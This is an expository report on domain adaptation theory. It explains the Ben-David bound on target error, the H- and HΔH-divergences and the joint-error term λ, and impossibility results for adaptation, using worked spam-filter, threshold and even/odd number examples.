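# Domain adaptation bounds as a measure of how far evidence carries from one domain to another

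## What is the problem of carrying a finding from one domain to another?

People often apply findings from one setting to another, such as from animals to patients or from a scale model to a bridge, but they can rarely quantify how well a finding carries over. Domain adaptation is a branch of machine learning that studies this problem for prediction rules that learn from one kind of data and are then used on another. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. Software trained on other scanners' images fails on the new scanner's images because they differ. Domain adaptation bounds are theorems that set an upper limit on how often a rule will be wrong on the new data. The limit is the sum of the rule's error on the old data, a measured distance between the two kinds of data, and a term for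 how well any single rule can suit both.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, introduce the subject with a spam filter. A mail provider trains the filter on a large collection of messages, labeled spam or not spam, that a group of current users received. Then a new user opens an account. The filter ought to help, assuming users generally agree about what spam is, but every user receives a different mix of mail. The provider can measure how often the filter errs on the group's mail, and wants to know how often it will err on the new user's.

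### Domains, hypotheses and errors

Ben-David and colleagues define a domain as a probability distribution over inputs together with a labelling function that gives each input its correct label. For the filter, an input is a message and the label is 1 for spam or 0 for good mail. The distribution determines how likely each message is to appear. Where the label is not settled, the labelling function may take a value between 0 and 1, so a newsletter that three recipients in twenty regard as spam would have the value 0.15. The source is the domain the evidence comes from, here the group's mail and verdicts. The target is the domain the conclusion is about, here the new user's mail and verdicts.

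A hypothesis is a rule that predicts a label from an input. The trained filter is one, and "spam if the message contains the word *prize*" is another. The hypothesis class, written H, is the set of rules from which the training procedure may choose. A typical class for text contains every rule that gives each word a weight and calls a message spam if the total weight of its words passes a threshold. The source error of a hypothesis is the probability that it is wrong on an input drawn from the source, and its target error is the same probability for the target. The provider can't observe either error directly and can only count mistakes on a sample.

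Counting mistakes requires labelled data, meaning inputs with their correct answers. The new user's inbox contains only unlabelled data, which are inputs without answers. Bickel and Scheffer, in *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples*, describe a commercial email provider with several million accounts. Its users will not tag their own spam, and privacy law forbids the researchers to read personal messages, although an automated procedure may process them. The provider therefore has labelled messages for the source but only unlabelled messages for the target.

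Another term concerns the richness of the hypothesis class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe a filter that memorises every message a user has marked as spam. The filter makes no mistakes on the mail it has already processed, but that is no evidence about a message with new wording. A class that contains a rule to fit any set of verdicts has the same defect. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures this flexibility. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) defines it as the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way.

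The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for the rules "spam if the word *free* appears at least *t* times", with one rule for each value of *t*. A single message with three occurrences is spam if *t* = 3 and good if *t* = 4. But if a second message has five occurrences, no value of *t* makes the first spam and the second good, and every other pair has the same problem. The weighted-word rules that Ben-David and colleagues apply to product reviews, with 1,600 words and word pairs, have a VC dimension of 1,601. The VC dimension is not simply a count of adjustable parameters, and *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* warns that some classes with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension. Richer classes need more data, and a class of infinite VC dimension is not learnable in the standard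 sense of the theory, however much data there is.

### What an ordinary guarantee needs

Suppose for a moment that there is no new user, and the provider only wants to know how the filter will do on further mail to the same group. Learning theory has a good answer. For a class with a finite number of rules, Kouw and Loog give it in this form, where *n* is the number of labelled messages and |H| the number of rules:

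true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ]

The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the sample. With a million rules, ten thousand messages and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.03. So if a filter gets 2% of its training messages wrong, we can be 95% confident that its true error is below 5%.

The bound rests on the same reasoning as an opinion poll. The probability that the rule misclassifies a message drawn at random from the group's mail equals the rule's true error, so over many messages the observed share of mistakes settles near that error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, bounds how fast it settles. The term ln |H| accounts for choosing the rule after looking at the data, because among a million rules a few will look good by luck. For infinite classes of rules, a term based on the VC dimension replaces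 it.

von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, set out what the argument assumes. It makes no assumption about the distribution itself, which may have any shape and may be wholly unknown. It does assume that the examples are independent draws from that distribution, and that the distribution stays fixed, so that future cases come from it as well. Their example of a broken assumption is drug discovery. Tests on chemical compounds are expensive, so chemists choose with care which compounds to test, and the compounds with known labels are not a representative sample of compounds in general.

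The assumption of one fixed distribution is false for the new user, so the guarantee no longer applies. As Kouw and Loog point out, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average strays from its own true value, which here is the source error. With ten million messages from the group instead of ten thousand, the square root shrinks to about 0.001. The provider then knows the source error almost exactly but knows no more than before about the gap between source error and target error. The inequality puts no limit on that gap. If a filter is wrong on 2% of the group's mail, and the new user receives only the kinds of messages in that 2%, the target error is 100%.

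### Different inputs and different labels

A domain has two parts, and two domains can differ in either. In an invented example, nine tenths of the group's mail is personal messages, on which the filter errs 1% of the time, and one tenth is newsletters, on which it errs 11% of the time, so its source error is 2%. One new user agrees with the group about every message but receives equal amounts of newsletters and personal mail, and for this user the filter is wrong 6% of the time. Another new user has the same mixture of mail as the group but labels every newsletter the opposite way, so the filter is wrong on 89% of the newsletters and 9.8% of all mail.

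Domains differ by covariate shift when their inputs are distributed differently but the correct label for each input stays the same. Bickel and Scheffer assume this in their model of spam filtering, where all users, and whoever labelled the training mail, agree on what counts as spam. They trained filters on public collections of mail and tested them on nine accounts. Seven held good mail that employees of the energy company Enron had received, and two held postings from German newsgroups on travel and architecture. They added spam from a separate source to each account. In training, they gave more weight to messages that resembled the mail in a user's unlabelled inbox. They measured the filter's ranking risk, which is the chance that it scores a random good message as more spam-like than a random piece of spam. When the inbox held many messages, the weighting cut this risk by 35 to 40%,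 though the risk was already small, under 2% in the accounts for which they plot it. The agreement among users was partly a product of the design, since they built the accounts from collections already sorted into spam and good mail.

Email users sometimes disagree about what counts as spam. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (Chang, Yih and McCann, 2008) studies messages that one recipient reasonably calls spam and another reasonably calls good, such as a company's monthly advertisement to its past customers. Microsoft's Hotmail service was polling more than 200,000 volunteers a day, each of whom judged a message from their own incoming mail. Chang and colleagues took 2,672,222 of these judged messages from April and May 2007, grouped the near-identical ones, and looked for groups on which the recipients disagreed. They estimated that gray mail made up at least 8.1% to 21.2% of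 all messages. The lower figure counts only groups in which between 20% and 80% of the verdicts were "spam". The higher figure counts any disagreement, so it may include some accidental verdicts.

With gray mail, the correct label for the same message can differ between users, and the new user may be one of the three in twenty who want the newsletter gone. Kouw and Loog call the pure case, with identical inputs and changed labels, concept shift. A provider can detect covariate shift by comparing the new user's inbox with the group's mail and seeing, for example, that newsletters are more numerous. The same comparison shows nothing unusual about a user who has the ordinary mixture of mail but unusual opinions about it, and Kouw and Loog conclude that adaptation to concept shift is impossible without labelled data from the target. Ben-David and colleagues need only some rule in H that does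 well on both source and target, and do not assume that the labels are identical.

### The same step as an argument from analogy

The provider would like to make what philosophers call an argument from analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), its premises are that a source S is similar to a target T in certain known respects and that S has some further feature Q, and its conclusion is that T also has Q, or something like it. "Source" and "target" are standard terms in both philosophy and machine learning. The stock example comes from Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that the other planets may well have inhabitants. Like the earth, they orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The earth supports life, so perhaps they do too. The provider would argue that the new user's mail resembles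 the group's in language, length and typical senders, and that because the filter is right about 98% of the group's mail, it will be right about something like 98% of the new user's.

Arguments of this form can be very good or worthless, and the form does not settle which. Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences does not settle it either, because a count does not separate the similarities that bear on the conclusion from those that don't. John Stuart Mill's view that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion suggests this method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects it with an example from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", among swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with" among line segments, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do. McKay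 (1997), in *Analogy and Argument*, makes the same complaint about logic textbooks, in whose standard presentation the strength of an analogy depends entirely on the relevance of the shared properties to the inferred one. Nobody has produced an acceptable general rule for such inferences. Even with the usual guidelines, philosophers disagree about Reid's argument. Susan Stebbing found it "not unplausible" because it claims so little, while Mill seems to have dismissed it because we know so little about the planets.

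A domain adaptation bound starts from much the same things, a finding about the source and some comparison of source with target, and gives an upper limit on the target error. The rest of this report asks how useful that limit is. A limit can be correct and still useless, for example if it is 1 or more, which theorists call vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1. A limit can also depend on a quantity that nobody can measure, most obviously one that requires the new user's labels. In the spam case, the provider can at least wait a month and see how the filter did. A bound would be most useful where waiting is impossible or unsafe, as when tests on existing AI systems have to serve as evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. Those are also the cases where it is hardest to say what the source, the target and the distance between them would be.

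## How does the Ben-David bound work?

Ben-David and colleagues start with a simpler bound on the target error, and its defects explain the form of their final three-part bound.

### A simpler bound and its two faults

The simpler bound holds for any hypothesis whatever:

target error ≤ source error + L1 distance + labelling difference

A set of inputs, such as all messages written in German, can have different probabilities in the source and the target. The L1 distance between the two input distributions is twice the largest such difference over all sets. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no inputs in common. The labelling difference is the probability that an input's correct label differs between the two domains.

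The proof goes from source to target in two steps. The first replaces the source's labels with the target's, which raises the hypothesis's error by at most the labelling difference, averaged over the source's inputs. The second replaces the source's inputs with the target's. The hypothesis is now wrong on a fixed set of inputs, and the L1 distance limits how much more probable any set can become. Taking the steps in the opposite order gives the same result, except that the labelling difference is averaged over the target's inputs. The theorem uses the smaller average. Half the L1 distance would be enough, because the L1 distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any one set. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) states the result with the total variation distance, which usually means half the L1 distance.

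In the spam example, one invented user differs from the group only in receiving more newsletters. The set of emails with the largest difference in probability is the newsletters, which make up 50% of this user's mail and 10% of the group's. The L1 distance is 0.8 and the bound is 0.82, but the filter's error for this user is only 0.06. The other user differs only in opinions about newsletters, so the L1 distance is 0. The labelling difference is 0.1 and the bound is 0.12, a little above the actual error of 0.098.

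One fault of this bound is that nobody can estimate the L1 distance from samples without knowing more about the distributions. Almost every email is unique, so the set of messages in the group's sample has a frequency of 100% in that sample and 0% in the new user's. The two samples therefore look as far apart as possible even if the same process produced both. A cleverer method would not help, according to a theorem by Batu and co-workers that Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004) report in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*. If there are *n* possible inputs, then for every method of comparing samples there are two distributions at a distance of at least 1/3 that the method will very probably fail to tell apart, unless the sample size is on the order of *n* to the power 2/3. For a trillion possible inputs, that is about a hundred million. With infinitely many possible inputs, no fixed sample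 size is enough.

The other fault is that the L1 distance counts differences that don't affect the error of any rule the provider might use. Kifer and colleagues give the example of two distributions over the real numbers that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. Their distance can be 0.2, which would add twenty percentage points to the limit on the target error in the bound above, even though no sensible spam filter depends on the ninth decimal digit.

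### Measuring only the differences that the rules can pick out

Considering fewer sets fixes both faults. Kifer and colleagues wanted to detect changes in the process behind a stream of data, for example when the beams coming out of a factory began to have a different spread of strengths although the number of defective ones stayed the same. They first fixed a collection of sets that the user cares about. They then compared a window of recent readings with an earlier window, defining the distance as twice the largest change in probability of any set in the collection. When the readings are numbers and the sets are of the form "everything below *x*", this distance is twice the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a classical way to test whether two samples come from the same distribution.

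*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) brought the idea into learning theory by using the hypothesis class H to define the sets on which the two domains are compared. Each hypothesis picks out the set of inputs it labels 1. The H-divergence is twice the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any such set. It never exceeds the L1 distance, because it is a maximum over fewer sets, and if H has finite VC dimension, it can be estimated from samples of modest size.

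The estimate comes from an ordinary piece of machine learning. Put the unlabelled source inputs and the unlabelled target inputs together in equal numbers, and ask for the rule in H that best tells which are which. The rule labels an input 1 if it takes it for a target input. It makes two kinds of mistake, calling source inputs "target" and calling target inputs "source". Let *e* be its balanced error, the average of its error rates on the two groups. If the rule labels a share *a* of the source inputs 1 and a share *b* of the target inputs 1, then

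*e* = ½ [*a* + (1 − *b*)], so *b* − *a* = 1 − 2*e*

The difference *b* − *a* is how much the probability of the set this rule picks out differs between the two samples. The rule with the smallest *e* has the largest *b* − *a*, and twice that difference is the H-divergence between the samples, 2(1 − 2*e*). (This assumes that H contains the opposite of every rule in it, so the sign of the difference does not matter.) The divergence is 0 if the best rule does no better than chance (*e* = 0.5), 1.8 if it is wrong 5% of the time, and 2 if it is never wrong.

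Ben-David and colleagues applied the bound in 2006 to a program that labels each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. The source was about 2,500 labeled words from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the target was abstracts of biomedical papers. They used half a million unlabeled words from each to estimate the distance between the two. They compared three ways of representing the words. The first described each word and its context with about three million yes-or-no features. The second combined these features at random into 200 numbers. The third, structural correspondence learning, also produced 200 numbers, but chose them so that features appearing in similar contexts in the two kinds of text received similar values.

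| Representation | Loss on source training data | Estimated H-divergence | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

With the original features, a linear rule could tell newspaper from biomedical text with an error of about 5%, so the distance was near its maximum. The random projection made the two kinds of text nearly indistinguishable, but it also destroyed most of the information needed to mark the words, and the error on the target more than doubled. A small distance is therefore not enough to ensure a low target error. The figures also don't test the bound, since the loss in the table is a stand-in for the error rate and three representations are very few to infer a relationship from.

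Finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes is computationally intractable in general, so in practice people train a classifier to minimise a smoother quantity and use the error it reaches. That error may be larger than the smallest possible one, in which case the formula 2(1 − 2*e*) gives a divergence that is too low. A bound on target error needs a figure that is not too low, so the researchers in both papers say that what they compute is not a valid upper limit. If a classifier fails to tell the source from the target, the two may be close, or a better training method might have succeeded.

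### Why the bound needs disagreements

The H-divergence concerns the sets that single rules pick out. The error of a rule is something else, namely the probability of the set on which the rule disagrees with the correct label. In 2006 Ben-David and colleagues nevertheless put the H-divergence straight into their bound, which has the form

target error ≤ source error + H-divergence + λ

together with allowances for finite samples. Here λ is the joint error, the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single hypothesis in H achieves. At one step their proof takes the set on which two hypotheses disagree and limits the change in its probability by the H-divergence. But that set need not be one that any single hypothesis picks out.

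A small example shows that this can fail badly. Suppose that H contains two rules, "spam if the message contains *free*" and "spam if it contains *prize*", along with their opposites. In the source, half of the messages contain both words and half contain neither. In the target, half contain only *free* and half contain only *prize*. Each rule labels half of the messages spam in both domains, so the H-divergence is 0. Suppose also that the correct label in both domains is "spam if it contains *free*". The joint error λ is 0, because the *free* rule makes no errors in either domain. The *prize* rule has a source error of 0, because the two words always occur together in the source. The 2006 bound on the *prize* rule's target error is therefore 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, but its actual target error is 100%.

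The 2010 bound avoids this by comparing the domains only on sets of inputs where two hypotheses in H give different labels. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest difference between such a set's probability under the source and its probability under the target. (The symbol Δ stands for the symmetric difference of two sets, which contains the elements that belong to exactly one of them.) In the example, the *free* rule and the *prize* rule never disagree in the source and always disagree in the target, so the HΔH-divergence is 2. The bound includes half of this, which gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. A bound of 1 is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1, but the target error in this example is in fact 1.

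If H contains a rule that labels everything 0, the HΔH-divergence is at least as large as the H-divergence, because the set that any hypothesis labels 1 is also the set on which it disagrees with that rule. For such classes, estimating the HΔH-divergence from the error of a classifier trained to separate source from target can give too low a value for two reasons. The classifier may not be the best in H, and training searches only the sets that a single hypothesis labels 1, rather than all the sets on which two hypotheses disagree.

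### The proof

Write S(h) for the source error of a hypothesis h and T(h) for its target error. Write S(h, g) for the probability that two hypotheses h and g disagree on an input drawn from the source, and T(h, g) for the same probability in the target. Let D be the HΔH-divergence. Let h* be the hypothesis in H with the lowest sum of source and target error, which Ben-David and colleagues call the ideal joint hypothesis, so that λ = S(h*) + T(h*). The claim is that every h in H satisfies

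T(h) ≤ S(h) + ½D + λ

The proof needs only one fact about errors, the triangle inequality. Suppose that h is wrong on some input. Then either h* is wrong there as well, or h* is right and the two disagree. So the inputs on which h is wrong all lie in one or other of two sets, and

T(h) ≤ T(h*) + T(h, h*)

The last term is a rate of disagreement in the target. It equals the rate of disagreement in the source plus whatever the difference between the two rates may be, hence

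T(h) ≤ T(h*) + S(h, h*) + |T(h, h*) − S(h, h*)|

Both h and h* belong to H. The set on which they disagree is therefore one of the sets over which the HΔH-divergence takes its maximum, and the difference in its probability cannot exceed half of D:

T(h) ≤ T(h*) + S(h, h*) + ½D

What remains is a rate of disagreement in the source. If h and h* disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong there, so S(h, h*) is at most S(h) + S(h*), and

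T(h) ≤ T(h*) + S(h) + S(h*) + ½D

The two terms in h* add up to λ, which completes the proof.

Each line of the derivation can loosen the bound. The triangle inequality is exact only when certain sets do not overlap. The step that introduces D replaces one particular pair of hypotheses with the worst pair in the class, because h* is unknown. The result holds for every hypothesis in H at once, so the provider may choose the filter by any method, even after studying the data. Repeating the steps with source and target exchanged shows that the source and target errors of any h in H differ by at most ½D + λ.

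### Thresholds on a line

In the simplest useful class of hypotheses, each input is a number *x*, and each hypothesis labels an input 1 if *x* is at least some threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. Two hypotheses give different labels to the inputs between their thresholds, so the HΔH-divergence depends only on the probabilities of intervals in the two domains.

Let the source be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the target uniform on the interval from 0.1 to 1.1, and let the true threshold be 0.5 in both. The provider has guessed 0.55. This guess is wrong on inputs between 0.5 and 0.55, which have probability 0.05 in either domain. The interval on which the two domains differ most is the one from 0 to 0.1 (or, equally, the one from 1 to 1.1), with a difference of 0.1. The threshold 0.5 makes no mistakes anywhere, so λ is 0. The bound is

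0.05 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.15

which is three times the actual target error. The excess comes from regions near the ends of the line, where the domains differ but where the guess and the truth agree. The provider could in principle have guessed a threshold that was wrong there, and the HΔH-divergence covers all possible guesses.

Now suppose the true threshold in the target is 0.7, while the source stays the same. A threshold *t* between 0.5 and 0.7 has a source error of *t* − 0.5 and a target error of 0.7 − *t*, which add up to 0.2. Thresholds outside that range have a larger combined error, so λ is 0.2. The bound for the guess of 0.55 rises to 0.35, while its actual target error is 0.15. A guess of 0.45 would have the same source error of 0.05 and the same divergence, and therefore the same bound, but its target error would be 0.25. The bound doesn't depend on which side of the true source threshold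 a guess is on.

In this case λ equals the labelling difference of the simpler bound, but the two can differ. Suppose that in both domains the correct label is 1 only for inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. The labels agree everywhere, so the labelling difference is 0. But no threshold can assign 1 only to a middle interval. The best option is to label everything 0, which is wrong 20% of the time in each domain, so λ is 0.4. A large λ can therefore mean either that the two domains need different rules or that the class contains no good rule for either.

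If a class H is too poor for the source, the provider can see this in its high source error. But H may also contain an excellent rule for the source and none that is good for both domains, and the provider can't detect this from the source data. Ben-David and colleagues (2006) point out that such a case can always be constructed, though they expect it to be rare in realistic problems when H is rich enough. Calculating λ requires target labels, and *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that the data available for training cannot in general replace them.

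### Domains that never overlap

In the threshold example, the HΔH-divergence and the L1 distance are both 0.2, so the more refined HΔH-divergence doesn't tighten the bound. Even and odd numbers show the opposite extreme. Let the source be the even numbers from 0 to 198, each equally likely, and let the target be the odd numbers from 1 to 199. The set of even numbers has probability 1 in the source and 0 in the target, so the L1 distance is 2, its maximum, and the simpler bound is vacuous for every hypothesis.

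For thresholds, the sets that matter are runs of consecutive whole numbers. Even and odd numbers alternate, so their counts in any run differ by at most one. Each number has probability 0.01 in its own domain, so the largest difference between a run's probabilities in the two domains is 0.01, which is the value used in the bound.

Suppose that the correct label is 1 from 100 upwards in both domains. A threshold of 110 is wrong on the five even numbers from 100 to 108 and the five odd numbers from 101 to 109. Its error is 0.05 in each domain, and the bound on its error for odd numbers is 0.06. Data about even numbers are excellent evidence about odd numbers here, even though the provider has never seen an odd number. The same would be true for any class of rules whose labels don't depend on whether a number is even or odd. More generally, Ben-David and colleagues point out that inputs found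 in only one domain raise the HΔH-divergence only where hypotheses in H disagree about them.

The result depends on the hypothesis class. If we add two rules to the thresholds, "1 if *x* is even" and "always 0", the HΔH-divergence rises to 2, because these two rules disagree on exactly the even numbers. The bound then becomes vacuous for every hypothesis in the class, including the thresholds, whose actual errors have not changed. A bound this loose is justified when the class is rich enough. The class of all possible rules, for example, includes one that is correct on every even number and labels every odd number 1. It has source error 0 and target error 0.5, because half of the odd numbers in the target lie below 100. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same dependence with two samples of points that lie mixed together. A linear classifier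 fails to separate them and a more flexible one separates them fairly well, so the divergence on the same data is very different for the two classes.

In this theory, the distance between two domains therefore depends on the set of rules under consideration. Enlarging the set can only lower λ, because more rules might suit both domains, and can only raise the divergence, because more pairs of rules might disagree. A small bound requires a set that is rich enough for the task but whose rules are insensitive to whatever distinguishes the source from the target. Such a set is obvious in the even-numbers example because the example was built that way.

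Even where the class is well chosen, the bound adds the divergence to the source error rather than multiplying by it. In the example, a threshold of 99 makes no mistakes on even numbers but is wrong about 99, so its target error is 0.01. The bound is also 0.01, so it is exact here. A provider with a source error of one in a hundred thousand and a half-divergence of 0.01 would have to allow for a target error of about one in a hundred, a thousand times higher. Kifer and colleagues noticed a related weakness in their distance, which counts a fall in a set's probability from 0.5 to 0.4 the same as a fall from 0.1 to 0. They proposed variants that give more weight to changes in rare sets and found them better at detecting change, but the Ben-David bound uses the additive form.

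### What finite samples add

So far D has been the true divergence between two distributions. The provider has only samples. If D̂ is the HΔH-divergence computed from *m*′ unlabelled inputs from each domain, Ben-David and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

T(h) ≤ S(h) + ½D̂ + 4√[ (2*d* ln(2*m*′) + ln(2/δ)) / *m*′ ] + λ

Here *d* is the VC dimension of H, and δ is the risk that the inequality fails because the samples are unrepresentative. The bound uses 2*d* because the sets on which two hypotheses disagree form a richer collection than the sets that single hypotheses pick out. For thresholds, the disagreement sets are intervals, which can label two points in every possible way, so the VC dimension rises from 1 to 2. The paper takes 2*d* as the limit in general, but it treats a disagreement between two hypotheses as a small network of linear threshold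 units, which fits weighted-word rules better than arbitrary classes.

The form of the term goes back to Kifer and colleagues. For a rescaled relative of the H-divergence they prove that the chance of a sample estimate being off by more than ε is at most

2 (2*m*)^*d* e^(−*m*ε²/16)

for two samples of size *m*. The exponential is the familiar effect of averaging over many cases. The factor (2*m*)^*d* does the work that the number of rules |H| did in the ordinary guarantee. H may contain infinitely many rules, but on the 2*m* inputs that the provider actually has, a class of VC dimension *d* can pick out only about (2*m*)^*d* different subsets at most. Setting the whole expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives 4√[(*d* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ))/*m*], and replacing *d* by 2*d* gives the term in the bound. The 4 is more generous than it has to be. It limits the error in estimating D, and the bound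 needs only half of D, so a 2 would have been enough.

For thresholds, with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.19. With a million it is 0.02. The source error is also an estimate and needs an allowance of its own, which for 10,000 labelled inputs comes to 0.08 by the formula in the 2006 paper. If the guess of 0.55 in the first threshold example has a measured source error of 0.05, and the measured half-divergence is 0.1, the full bound is

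0.05 + 0.08 + 0.1 + 0.19 + 0 = 0.42

with a confidence of at least 90%, since each allowance may fail 5% of the time. The actual target error is still 0.05. More than half of the bound now comes from uncertainty about quantities that the provider could have pinned down with more data. More data would not reduce the true divergence or λ.

The term grows quickly with the richness of the class. Ben-David and colleagues applied weighted-word rules with a VC dimension of 1,601 to product reviews. For these rules, samples of 10,000 unlabelled texts from each domain give a value of about 7, which makes the bound vacuous. Bringing the term down to 1 takes some 730,000 texts from each domain, and bringing it down to 0.1 takes nearly 100 million. They had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each kind of product. When they approximated the bound, they left the term out because they considered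 these samples large, although the formula gives it a value of about 9. They did say that they had far too little data for the full bound to yield meaningful numbers.

Their estimates of the distance may have been off by much less than that. The term has to hold simultaneously for every pair of distributions and every pair of rules in the class, so an estimate on particular data may be far more accurate than the worst case. But the bound guarantees only worst-case accuracy. Ben-David and colleagues left open whether bounds that depend on the data at hand, instead of the VC dimension, could be tighter for their measure of divergence.

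## What must be assumed about the target that data cannot show?

More unlabelled data would shrink the sampling terms of the bound, and a better search would improve the estimate of the divergence, but neither would help estimate λ, the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single hypothesis in H achieves. The target error depends on the new user's verdicts, and the provider has only the new user's messages.

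Suppose two new users receive exactly the same mixture of mail as the group. One agrees with the group about every message. The other is the dissenter described earlier, who reverses the label of every newsletter, a tenth of the mail. Any rule is wrong about each newsletter for either the group or the dissenter, so λ is at least 0.1 for the dissenter. For the agreeing user it is at most 0.04, because the existing filter is wrong on 2% of the mail in each domain. The provider has the same group labels in both cases, and the two inboxes look alike, so any formula that computes λ from these data gives both users the same value, which is wrong for at least one of them. The source labels do give a lower bound on λ, since the sum can't be lower than the lowest source error in H, but a bound on target error needs an upper bound on λ.

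Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge in their 2010 paper that to calculate λ they would have to estimate the target error of the ideal joint hypothesis independently of the source data, and that anyone with enough target data to do that accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. Philosophers of science call a similar problem the extrapolator's circle. For their product reviews, the researchers judged λ small enough to ignore and left it out of the calculation. They expected that one rule could work well for all products by giving positive weight to all positive words and negative weight to all negative ones. This assumption about language is plausible but has exceptions. The favourable book review they print as an example praises a "heartwrenching" plot and mentions tears, which would be bad signs in a review of a kitchen appliance.

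### Three assumptions, and which pairs of them fail

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues examine whether any method, including one that studies the new user's inbox while choosing the rule, could manage with weaker assumptions. They define a learner as any procedure that takes a labelled sample from the source and an unlabelled sample from the target and returns a rule. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, the target error of its rule is within a small margin of the lowest error any rule in H can achieve. An assumption about the two domains is sufficient if some learner, given large enough samples, succeeds on every pair of domains that satisfies it.

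"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" considers three assumptions: a small HΔH-divergence, a small λ, and covariate shift. A small divergence and a small λ are together sufficient for adaptation, and the learner need only pick the rule with the fewest mistakes on the source sample. Covariate shift with only one of the other two assumptions is not sufficient.

The even and odd numbers from the previous section prove the case of small divergence with covariate shift. The threshold rules are the same, with a half-divergence of 0.01, but every even number in the source now has the label 0. In one possible target, A, every odd number has the label 0, and in another, B, every odd number has the label 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no number occurs in both domains, so none has two different labels.

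The learner receives a list of even numbers, each labelled 0, and a list of unlabelled odd numbers. These lists look the same whether the target is A or B. Whatever rule the learner returns, it is wrong about each odd number in exactly one of the two cases, so its target errors for A and B add up to 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Because the samples are random, this means that for at least one of the two targets, the learner's error is at least 0.5 with probability at least 0.5. Yet H contains a perfect rule for each target, "always 0" for A and "always 1" for B. Larger samples would not help, since even a learner that had seen all 200 numbers could not tell A from B. The divergence can also be as small as we like, because with *N* numbers on each side the half-divergence is 1/*N*.

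λ is what separates the two cases. For target A it is 0. For target B the best compromise is the threshold 1, which is wrong about 99 of the 100 even numbers and none of the odd ones, so λ is 0.99. The bound on the rule "always 0" is therefore 0.01 for A and 1 for B, and its actual errors are 0 and 1. The bound is almost exact in both cases, but the provider has no means of finding out which case applies. Most people would bet on A, since the odd numbers lie between even numbers that all have the label 0. That bet rests on a further assumption, that neighbouring numbers tend to share a label. It may well be reasonable, but it does not come from the data.

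Real domains may overlap, whereas these two have no inputs in common, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that a slight overlap would change nothing important. If the missing inputs had a very small probability in the source, a sample of ordinary size would still hardly ever contain them. They also point out that when the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input will rarely turn up in both samples. Any pattern of labels in the two samples is then consistent with covariate shift. Nearly every email is unique, so the covariate shift assumption can be tested mainly on mass mailings, which reach many people in near-identical copies. Chang and co-workers found that recipients disagreed about this kind of mail.

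The example for small λ with covariate shift has a source spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a target that lies entirely between 0.99 and 1. The rules label an input 1 if it is below a threshold. The correct label in the source is 1 up to 0.97, 0 from there to 0.99, and 1 above that. Only 1% of the source lies above 0.99, so mislabeling all of that strip adds just 0.01 to a rule's source error. If the target's inputs all have the label 0, a threshold of 0.97 has source error 0.01 and target error 0. If they all have the label 1, the rule "always 1" has source error 0.02 and target error 0. So λ is at most 0.02 either way. If the target's inputs fall in the gaps between the source's inputs in that strip, no input appears in both domains, so covariate shift also holds either way, and the learner again can't tell the cases apart. The half-divergence is 0.99, so the bound is vacuous or close to it.

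The same strip shows the risk in a popular remedy, giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Suppose source and target now share inputs in the strip. Ordinary training picks the threshold 0.97, because its source error of 0.01 is lower than the 0.02 of "always 1", and so labels the whole target 0. Weighted training looks only at source examples from the strip, which all have the label 1, and so labels the whole target 1. Under covariate shift, the weighted rule is right about every target input and the ordinary rule about none. If the target's labels are reversed, so are these results. The divergence is the same in both cases, and λ is small in both. Bickel and Scheffer's weighting improved their spam filters, but on accounts constructed so that everybody agreed about what was spam.

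The later paper *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) examines how much data is enough if the domains do share their inputs. It finds that the samples have to be large, but that most of them can be unlabelled target inputs, which are cheap. The labelled source sample then need be no larger than ordinary learning theory requires for the VC dimension of the class. Size matters because, with *N* equally likely inputs, two samples usually have no input in common until each contains about √*N* of them. For a trillion possible inputs that is a million, and with smaller samples the source labels usually cannot establish the label of any sampled target input with certainty.

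Ben-David and colleagues hoped that others would find better assumptions that are precise enough to prove guarantees from and that a specialist in the field could judge true or false of a particular task. The assumption that λ is small is precise enough, but whether a specialist can judge it depends on the task. A linguist may have a view about positive words, but it is hard to say who could judge it for a stranger's opinion of newsletters.

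### Making two domains look alike

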